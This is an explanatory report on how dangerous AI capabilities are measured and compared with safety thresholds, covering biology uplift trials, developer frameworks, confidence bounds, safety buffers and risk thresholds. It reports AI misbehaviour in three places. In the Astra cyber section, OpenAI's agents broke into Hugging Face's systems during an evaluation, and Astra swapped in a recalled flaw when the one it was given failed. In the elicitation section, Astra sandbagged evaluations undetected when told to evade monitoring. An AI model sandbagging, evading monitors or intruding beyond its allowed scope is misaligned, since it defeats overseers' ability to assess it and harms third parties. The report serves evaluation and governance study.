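The effect size expresses how much better one group did than the other, often as the success rate of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 2 means people with the model succeeded twice as often, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. Researchers report an interval around the estimate to show which effects are reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes 1, they have not ruled out that the model has no effect.

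### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques.

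Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

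The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial was therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

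Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. The main result therefore does not show that the models gave no help.

### What the graded analysis adds

Nine people in total completed the core sequence, but many more made partial progress. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

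Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because the same people appear at every step and nobody can reach a late step without completing the earlier ones. A few unusually capable people in the AI group could have put it ahead on nearly every step. Chance could therefore produce a result at least this lopsided in AI's favour much more often than 22 independent coin tosses would, which is about once in 180,000 trials.

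Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the results of all five tasks. The model allows for differences in participants' skill and assumes that the effects of AI on the tasks are related, so strong evidence from one task can inform the estimate for another. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it.

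The 95% interval for this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from AI reducing successes by about a quarter to AI more than doubling them. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, which favours a modest benefit but doesn't establish one. Hong and colleagues also added the pooled analysis after the fact because so few people had completed the tasks, so another trial would need to confirm the result.

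The graded results still suggest that an effect much larger than 2.6 times on a typical task is unlikely for these models and users. According to the results and chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The AI group requested its first materials sooner, but was about as likely as the other group to request the right ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

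Hong and colleagues warn against treating these results as a worst case, because they tested mid-2025 models and some participants hardly used the models. A newer model that reliably chose the right DNA sequences might remove the obstacle that held this group back.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a much larger effect for a written task. Non-experts tried to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 is well above 1, which is good evidence that the models helped with the writing.

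A 20% success rate means odds of 0.25, because 20 people succeed for every 80 who fail. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 gives 1.175, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the original rate. The increase depends on the starting rate, as these invented rates show.

| Success with the internet alone | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
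| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". That figure is roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded.

The 4.7 and the 1.42 from the laboratory trial are not directly comparable, because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a ratio of success rates. For growing cells, where both can be calculated, the ratio of success rates was 1.25 and the odds ratio was about 1.8. Part of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from the choice of statistic.

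Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. Someone who has to produce a document can ask a model to write most of it, so the result largely measures the model's own ability. In the laboratory, people have to carry out the instructions themselves, keep the cells free of contamination and recognise when something has gone wrong. A novice may also fail to notice a mistake in the model's advice.

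AISI grades AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential part is missing. It has confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols are workable, but this does not show that the non-experts who produced them could follow them. A good plan may be a necessary step towards harm. The AISI study suggests that models make this step much easier, but later steps may still stop most people.

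### The case for harder tests

Results like these fit an argument in the blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024). Righetti, who was later a senior author on the laboratory trial, points out that most tests are informative in only one direction. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, because the test is so much easier than causing real harm.

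Righetti imagines a developer whose model answers biology questions as well as PhD students. Sceptics reply that knowing facts is different from making experiments work, so the developer tests whether the model can work out why an experiment failed. When a later model passes that test, sceptics can say that a novice wouldn't know what to ask it. Each pass leads to a harder test, and none justifies expensive safeguards. Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on.

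Later results partly support this. In 2024, Righetti cited a study in which models were well below PhD level at diagnosing failed experiments. By December 2025, AISI reported that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at such troubleshooting in its own tests. But the laboratory trial, which used models from earlier that year, found no clear effect on what novices could complete.

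Righetti proposes starting with the evidence that would persuade people to accept large costs, and designing the test to produce it. The ideal test would be a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI and half with only the internet. Each participant would have $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the techniques themselves.

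The 2025 trial came closer to this than written tests do, but it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Its low completion rates also point to a weakness in the proposal, because a test that almost everyone fails cannot distinguish the two groups. If AI raised success from 1% to 3%, a trial would need about 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Yet that increase could matter a great deal if thousands of people might make the attempt.

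Finer grading helps with this problem because it yields information even from people who don't finish. Researchers can see whether AI moves people past the hardest steps, and can predict more confidently what would happen with more time or a better model. Grading also shows when a model has failed an easy test only narrowly. Even a clear failure is reassuring only if the elicitation was good enough. For example, on AISI's range, a model that looks incapable at 10 million tokens may take over the whole network at 100 million.

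Grading cannot make up for an easy test, however. Marking a biology quiz more finely measures quiz performance better, but it does not show how far doing well on the quiz is from being able to make a weapon. That requires harder tests with the right participants. A trial with complete novices may miss the danger from someone who has a few months of laboratory experience and can make better use of the model's advice.

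A precise effect size also doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. If the groups with and without AI both usually succeeded, the activity would be alarming, but restricting the model would do little to prevent it. If AI raised success from almost nothing to 5%, restrictions could prevent most of the successes, but people might disagree about whether that justified them. Righetti asks whether 5% success would warrant drastic action, or whether it should take 50%, and leaves the question open.

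## Comparing a score with a capability threshold

Leading AI developers use published safety frameworks to turn scores into levels. A framework lists the capabilities the company watches, the levels at which they become a serious concern, and what the company will do at each level. Most levels are written descriptions, so people have to judge whether test results match them.

### How the frameworks define their levels

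OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering work without a person. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as High if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws the defenders don't know about) against well-defended systems, or if it meaningfully helps with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

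Anthropic (2026) divides biological and chemical capabilities at almost the same point. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could help develop new ones. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to do the work of large teams of top researchers, or to speed that work up dramatically.

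Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also relies on descriptions, called critical capability levels, and uses test scores as early warnings. Microsoft's 2025 framework sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk after a detailed assessment. In August 2025, xAI instead made benchmark scores themselves the criteria. For example, it required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests.

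| Developer | Levels | Basis for the level | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Description, with test scores as indicators | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | CB-1, CB-2 | Description, with tests and expert judgement | CB-1: real-time filters against weapons requests |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Description, with test scores as early warnings | Security and deployment safeguards |
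| Microsoft | Low to critical | Judgement after an assessment | High or critical: further review and safeguards before deployment |
| xAI | None | Benchmark scores | Safeguards that bring the score within the limit |

xAI's limit is the easiest to check, but it measures a safeguard and not a capability. A very capable model that refuses 96% of the requests meets it, and so does a weak model that refuses just as often. The score therefore doesn't show when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

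### How OpenAI uses numbers in biology

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each of its biology tests. For the four tests that concern the High level, it based the thresholds on how well human experts did. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had these results.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
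| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes so that safety training doesn't hide what the model can do. On the hands-on test, Astra passes the threshold only because of this adjustment. Its score was equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and the adjustment added 16 more. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

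With the adjustment, Astra was above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High capability as a precaution. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three tests because models may have reached the limit of what the tests can measure. The thresholds are also less exact than they look. The 36.4% threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, so it depends on how well the best two or three of them happened to score.

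For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. It scored 0.528 on one test, against a threshold of 0.6, and a version without safety refusals scored 0.45 on another, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI acknowledged that thresholds were difficult to set for three of the tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the thresholds that inform its assessment are themselves partly a matter of judgement.

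### Astra's move to Critical in cyber-security

OpenAI published no pass mark for its cyber decision. A model fits the description of Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day but gave few details of the results. OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network access and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development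 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI published three kinds of evidence that day and in the system card two days later.

The first was ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

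OpenAI's own experts then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, Astra started from an ordinary user account and took control within 12 hours.

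Outside testing was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The published evidence strongly supports a large increase in capability. It is a matter of judgement whether successes against two hardened targets, along with the other flaws Astra found, amount to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

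The Critical level required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI encrypted the model's weights, required an alignment test before anyone could use the model internally, and initially limited outside access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. The level was only one reason for that summer's pauses. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a separate evaluation. OpenAI kept the Critical classification in its updates to the system card up to 29 September.

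### Why Claude Opus 5.5 is CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September without the additional safeguards in its products. For known weapons, it found the model broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had conservatively treated as passing the CB-1 threshold. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 the same way and used filters that detect and block attempts to get help with weapons. Anthropic has not established that any model actually passes CB-1, and it wrote of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that this was difficult to say with full confidence.

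For new weapons, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below CB-2. Experts then tried to use the model for relevant work and found that it still had its predecessor's weaknesses. It struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts and so did not reach CB-2.

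The published summary gives reasons for this conclusion but no score at which a model would reach CB-2. Anthropic was more specific about AI research. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic would expect a model able to replace its research staff to score 85%. It also reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress.

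Comparing each model with the one before can hide gradual change. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic considered its CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It then found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly better on automated tests, and that Opus 5.5 was similar to Mythos 5.1. Each step was small, but the total change since Mythos 5 matters more than the latest step. Anthropic partly guards against this problem by using experts to check for particular weaknesses.

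Anthropic applied different safeguards to models at the same level. It restricts the use of Opus 5.5 for biology research that could be either beneficial or harmful, although the model is below CB-2. Its next two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, were also CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic judged them well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons and released them without those wider restrictions. For Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests in this area because more capable models had already stayed below CB-2.

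### How much ten failures can show

A developer can use the same arithmetic as in the robot trials to put an upper bound on a model's success rate. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, which is the 95% upper bound. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four.

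| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 30 or more attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. If the model succeeds once in 30 attempts, the upper bound rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

These bounds are one-sided because the evaluator only wants to know how high the rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and its upper bound after ten failures would be 31%. An evaluator should choose between the two before testing, since a threshold of 28% would lie above the one-sided bound but below the two-sided one.

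METR's rule requires the whole interval to lie below the threshold. If the threshold is a 20% success rate, ten failures in ten attempts are not enough, because the upper bound is 26%. The developer needs 14 failures in a row to bring the upper bound below 20%, or 22 attempts if one of them succeeds. A developer that cannot run more attempts has to treat the model as above the threshold. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to test more thoroughly.

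As in NIST's staged trials, extra attempts after a poor result raise the chance of error. A developer might plan 14 attempts and, if one succeeds, run eight more to reach 22. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% has a 4.4% chance of failing all 14. It has another 2.6% chance of succeeding once in the first 14 and then failing the next eight. It would therefore be judged below the threshold 7% of the time, not 5%.

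More attempts also don't fix a poor choice of tasks. If a model fails ten times at each of three tasks, the 30 failures are not 30 independent pieces of evidence about everything an attacker might try. METR's time-horizon intervals do reflect the choice of tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, so the model would count as above a 16-hour threshold under the interval rule.

### Why an interval doesn't correct for weak elicitation

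A confidence interval describes how much a result might vary by chance if the evaluator repeated the same test. It does not account for a test that consistently underestimates what the model can do.

Suppose a model could complete 30% of a set of tasks with good tools but completes only 5% with the evaluator's poor tools. If it succeeds in 15 of 300 attempts, the 95% interval is about 3% to 8%. METR's rule would then place the model below a 20% threshold, even though its real capability is above 20%. Running 3,000 attempts would only narrow the interval around the same wrong figure.

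Errors in elicitation mostly lower the score, because poor prompts or tools can hide an ability, but even good ones usually can't create one the model lacks. For this reason, OpenAI describes its capability results for Astra as a lower bound. On one protein test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra scored 0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Because Astra is newer and generally stronger, its lower score is a reason to examine the test and the elicitation before concluding that the ability has disappeared.

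The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra could do this in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, if a model can hide its ability on request, a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, even when monitors find nothing wrong.

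An outside team's attempt to improve on the result can show how large the bias might be. If the team raises the score from 5% to 8%, the evaluator has some idea of how much bias might remain. The evaluator can then add a margin to the upper bound, although the size of the margin will be a judgement rather than a statistical result.

### Working out a safety buffer

A safety buffer must cover the growth in capability between tests. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 8 hours, horizons double every 4 months, and the developer tests every 4 months. A model line with a horizon just under 4 hours at one test will have a horizon just under 8 hours at the next. If the developer starts to act at 4 hours, it will always get a warning before the model line reaches the threshold.

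If the developer waited until the horizon reached 6 hours, a horizon of 5.9 hours would trigger nothing. The next models would pass 8 hours less than two months later, and the developer would not find out for about another two months.

The general formula is

trigger = threshold / 2^(months between tests / doubling time)

The trigger depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one part of the example.

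| Assumption | Action starts at |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, tests every 4 months | 4 hours |
| Tests every 2 months | 5.7 hours |
| Doubling every 3 months | 3.2 hours |
| Safeguards take 2 months to build | 2.8 hours |
| Better elicitation could raise the horizon by half | 2.7 hours |

In the fourth row, the developer needs time to finish the safeguards after the test that triggers them, so it has to look six months ahead instead of four. Testing more often can let a developer use a smaller buffer and a higher trigger, and so pay for safeguards later.

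The formula assumes smooth growth. A new model could more than double the previous horizon in one step, and then even a 4-hour trigger would give no warning. The developer can guard against this by testing a model during training as well as after it. To allow for measurement error as well, the developer can apply METR's interval rule and compare the upper end of the interval, instead of the central estimate, with the trigger.

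OpenAI's August announcement about Astra had a similar effect to a buffer, although no score defined it. Because OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical, it tightened security while testing continued.

### Choosing how difficult the tests should be

A warning at 4 hours requires tests that can distinguish a 3-hour model from a 5-hour one. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that testers report the highest level at which they detect a capability. It also assumes that tests can miss a capability but never overstate it, so the reported level is a lower bound.

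Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, which is the rate at which the tests there detect an ability that the AI really has. For an AI whose true level is above the threshold, the chance of detecting that it has crossed is

1 − e^(−S)

where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the AI's true level. If the tests have a sensitivity of 1 per level and the AI is one level past the threshold, the chance is 63%. At the moment of crossing, S is zero, so even good tests detect the change late. The average error follows from the same formula. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5 per level, testers would underestimate the AI by about two levels on average.

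The following example uses invented figures to compare three ways to spend the same testing budget. In it, the best current AI is at level 6, and the danger threshold is at level 10.

| Where the tests are | Chance of showing that a level 9 AI has passed level 8 | Chance of showing that a level 11 AI has passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All between levels 6 and 10 | 63% | 0% |
| All between levels 10 and 12 | 0% | 86% |
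| Half the budget in each range | 39% | 63% |

A developer that tests only near the current frontier can follow progress closely but will never detect that an AI has crossed the threshold. If it uses only very hard tests, it will probably detect the crossing but have no warning that it is coming. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing very hard tests with tests near the frontier, so that the developer can follow progress and limit how long a crossing goes unnoticed.

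The recommendation is sensible, but it is based on theory and simulations rather than a record of real detections. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivities are usually hard to estimate, and a single scale of danger is a strong simplification. The basic point does not depend on these details. ExploitBench could not measure further improvement once Astra scored 100%, so OpenAI needed harder targets to judge whether the model was Critical.

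### Fixed thresholds or graded judgement

Supporters of fixed thresholds worry more about what a company will do when a valuable product is ready than about measurement. If the company has promised to stop at a score of 50% and its model scores 53%, everyone can see whether it kept its promise, whereas a company that has promised to respond to "severe" risk can decide afterwards what "severe" means.

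*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an independent review, found a great deal of such language. It scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider", even for major steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, and if every company does that, they can all lower their standards without breaking their commitments.

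Vague wording also has legal consequences. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Precise thresholds would make enforcement easier, which could give companies a reason to keep theirs vague.

These scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written rather than what they did, and because the grading involved judgement. The review also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's evaluations, says the new policy places less weight on showing that a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models and has to discuss how any significantly more capable new model affects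 the previous report.

A good argument for this change is that a fixed score is only as reliable as the test behind it, and tests quickly become unreliable. A company that had promised in advance to treat 90% on ExploitBench as Critical might have classified Astra correctly, but partly because the model had memorized old flaws. A company that had relied on the retired protein test would have seen a score of zero. Experts can notice such problems and give the test less weight, which a fixed rule doesn't allow.

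The danger is that judgement becomes easier to bend as decisions become harder. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but argued that the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for later models. Anthropic has since reworded the CB-2 threshold. In a passage that ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces, the company calls the change a clarification and argues that its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold would still apply. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot easily test the claim because neither version of the threshold contains a number.

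OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that a described threshold can lead to costly action. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release before the evidence was conclusive. But this is one decision, made less than a month after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems. It doesn't show what a developer would do under stronger commercial pressure and without a recent incident.

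The two sides partly address different concerns, so a developer can adopt much of both. It can leave the final level to judgement but fix a score that automatically triggers further tests and tighter internal security, since a mistake there does fairly little harm. It can also set the procedure in advance, stating who decides, who can object and how it will explain any change to a threshold. Companies don't need better science to set such a procedure. Stelling and colleagues found that the widest gap between typical and best practice was in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 75%. Seven of the companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

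### What an evaluator should disclose

Outsiders can check a judgement only if they know what it was based on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM grades only how fully a developer reports an evaluation, so a weak test could still get a perfect grade if it was fully reported.

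The standard has six parts:

- **Relevance to the threat.** The developer should explain which danger the test concerns, give an example question and answer, and state what result would show that the capability is present or absent.
- **Construction and scoring.** Readers should learn how many questions there are, what type they are, who wrote the marking criteria and how well different markers agree. If an AI model does the marking, the developer should identify it and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.
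- **Elicitation.** The report should identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to bring out its best performance.
- **Results.** The developer should give an average or maximum with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- **Comparison with people.** Readers need to know who the human participants were, how the developer recruited and motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human comparison, the developer should explain why and offer another one.
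- **Interpretation.** The developer should connect the results to its conclusion, state what evidence would have changed that conclusion and whether it committed to this in advance, and predict how near-future models will perform. It should also report how long its staff had to consider the results before deployment and any notable disagreement among them.

The requirements in the last part are the most useful for the dispute over thresholds. A developer could state before testing that it will place a model in CB-2 if experts find the model's ideas as original as a specialist's. Nobody could reduce that condition to a percentage, but outsiders could still compare the experts' findings with it. Readers would also learn far more from a note that two of five reviewers disagreed than from the level alone.

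OpenAI's account of Astra's biology tests meets several of the requirements. It gives the number of questions, the size of the expert groups, the source of each threshold and the scores with and without refusals. These details show that the result of the hands-on test depended on how OpenAI treated 16 unanswered questions, as explained above.

Some details, such as an example question about a dangerous step, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

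## Setting different thresholds for different uses of the same model

The same score can be acceptable for one use of a model and too high for another. METR's 2024 protocol therefore sets separate thresholds for keeping the weights, using the model internally, deploying it, and building a stronger successor, such as one with four times the effective compute.

METR proposes three inputs for setting the threshold for each action. The first is risk tolerance, the chance of catastrophe that people will accept. In METR's example, each developer imposes less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, which may mean less than 0.1% from the next few increases in scale. The second is threat modelling, which estimates how likely a model with a given score is to cause a catastrophe.

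The third input is an adjustment to the measured score, which depends on the action being considered. Before training a successor, the developer has to ask whether it would be safe to hold the new model's weights, so it adds the expected gain from training. Before publishing weights, it adds the gain other people could get by training the model further. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 4 hours and the developer's limit is 5 hours. If outsiders could raise the horizon by half, the adjusted score for publication is 6 hours. If a successor would double it, the adjusted score for further training is 8 hours. Both are over the limit, so the developer can keep the model but should not publish it or build the successor yet.

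METR gave one deliberately cautious figure rather than recommending a full set of thresholds. It judged that if a model's horizon is below 1 hour, none of the four actions is likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models passed an hour during 2025 on METR's newer measure, so none of them is now below this figure. METR expected that a developer whose model reached a threshold would often do best to pause and build better tests, because expensive safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary. It also worried that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wanted.

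### From acceptable risk to an acceptable score

METR's first two inputs are hard to supply, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to do it. The paper distinguishes a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI developer might similarly limit how many percentage points its model may add to the chance of a cyber attack that causes a given amount of damage.

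The developer then builds a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm. The developer uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, given particular safeguards, and makes that level the capability threshold. The risk graph for machines also starts from possible harm, but its designers have already done this analysis and supply a short list of levels.

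Koessler and colleagues advise developers against relying on risk estimates for each release instead of capability thresholds, because the estimates are still too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare and hard to foresee. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model can exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. The results of capability tests are much less uncertain.

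Deriving a capability threshold requires the same unreliable risk estimates, which is why Koessler and colleagues want those estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. But a developer can make the estimates in advance, before a finished product depends on the result. It can also ask different experts to judge separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no single expert can easily sway the overall estimate.

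Starting from risk also lets developers compare different dangers. If a developer sets its cyber and biology thresholds separately, it may accept far more expected harm from one than from the other without noticing. Risk thresholds can measure both in the same unit, such as deaths or economic damage.

Someone still has to choose the limit, and limits in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

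### Margins for intolerable risks

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, advise developers to set their limits where a model adds substantial risk, before the risk becomes severe. For biology and related fields, they propose setting the limit at a model that is substantially more useful for planning and carrying out an attack than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals.

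Several of their recommendations depend on the use:

- **Published weights.** The limit should be well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it.
- **Unreliable safeguards.** Some thresholds should ignore safeguards altogether, because attackers can often get around them or remove them.
- **Available defences.** It may make sense to set a firm limit earlier for biology than for cyber attacks, since people can usually repair software faster than they can build physical defences.
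- **Uncertain estimates.** Regulators can forbid some sensitive uses, such as in healthcare, when the risk is too uncertain, even if the same model is acceptable elsewhere.

Raman and colleagues also want to avoid punishing developers for running sensitive tests. A small but detectable increase in risk should prompt more testing and work on safeguards, but should not by itself count as intolerable.

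A threshold of "halfway to expert level" is hard to apply. If novices score 20% on a test and experts score 60%, the halfway score is 40%. But a model with that score may give much more or much less than half the help an expert would, depending on whether the hardest questions cover the steps that stop most attackers. The margin is useful as a caution, but developers still need a risk model to know how much safety it adds.

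### One model considered for three uses

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's model completes 40% of 100 cyber-attack tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. The developer is considering giving the model to 500 vetted security staff, offering it as a public service, or publishing its weights. The developer will accept a use only if it adds no more than one serious attack every 50 years, or 0.02 a year.

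The risk model has three factors:

extra attacks per year = attackers with access × share who get past the safeguards × extra chance of success

The extra chance of success is the increase over an attacker's chance with existing tools. Experts estimate that it is 0.1% for a model that scores 40%, and that it grows tenfold with every additional 20 points. It would therefore be 0.01% at a score of 20% and 1% at 60%.

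| | Vetted staff | Public service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers with access each year | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Highest acceptable extra chance of success | 4% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Highest acceptable score | 72% | 46% | 6% |
| Model's score for this decision | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Result | Acceptable | Too high | Far too high |

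The figure of 0.5 attackers means the developer expects one dishonest staff member, or one thief using a staff account, every two years. The safeguards don't stop this attacker because the developer has switched them off for the whole group. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the safeguards.

For the public service, the highest acceptable extra chance is 0.02 / (1,000 × 1%), or 0.2%. This is twice the estimate for a score of 40%. On the experts' scale, the extra chance doubles with every six points, so the highest acceptable score is 46%.

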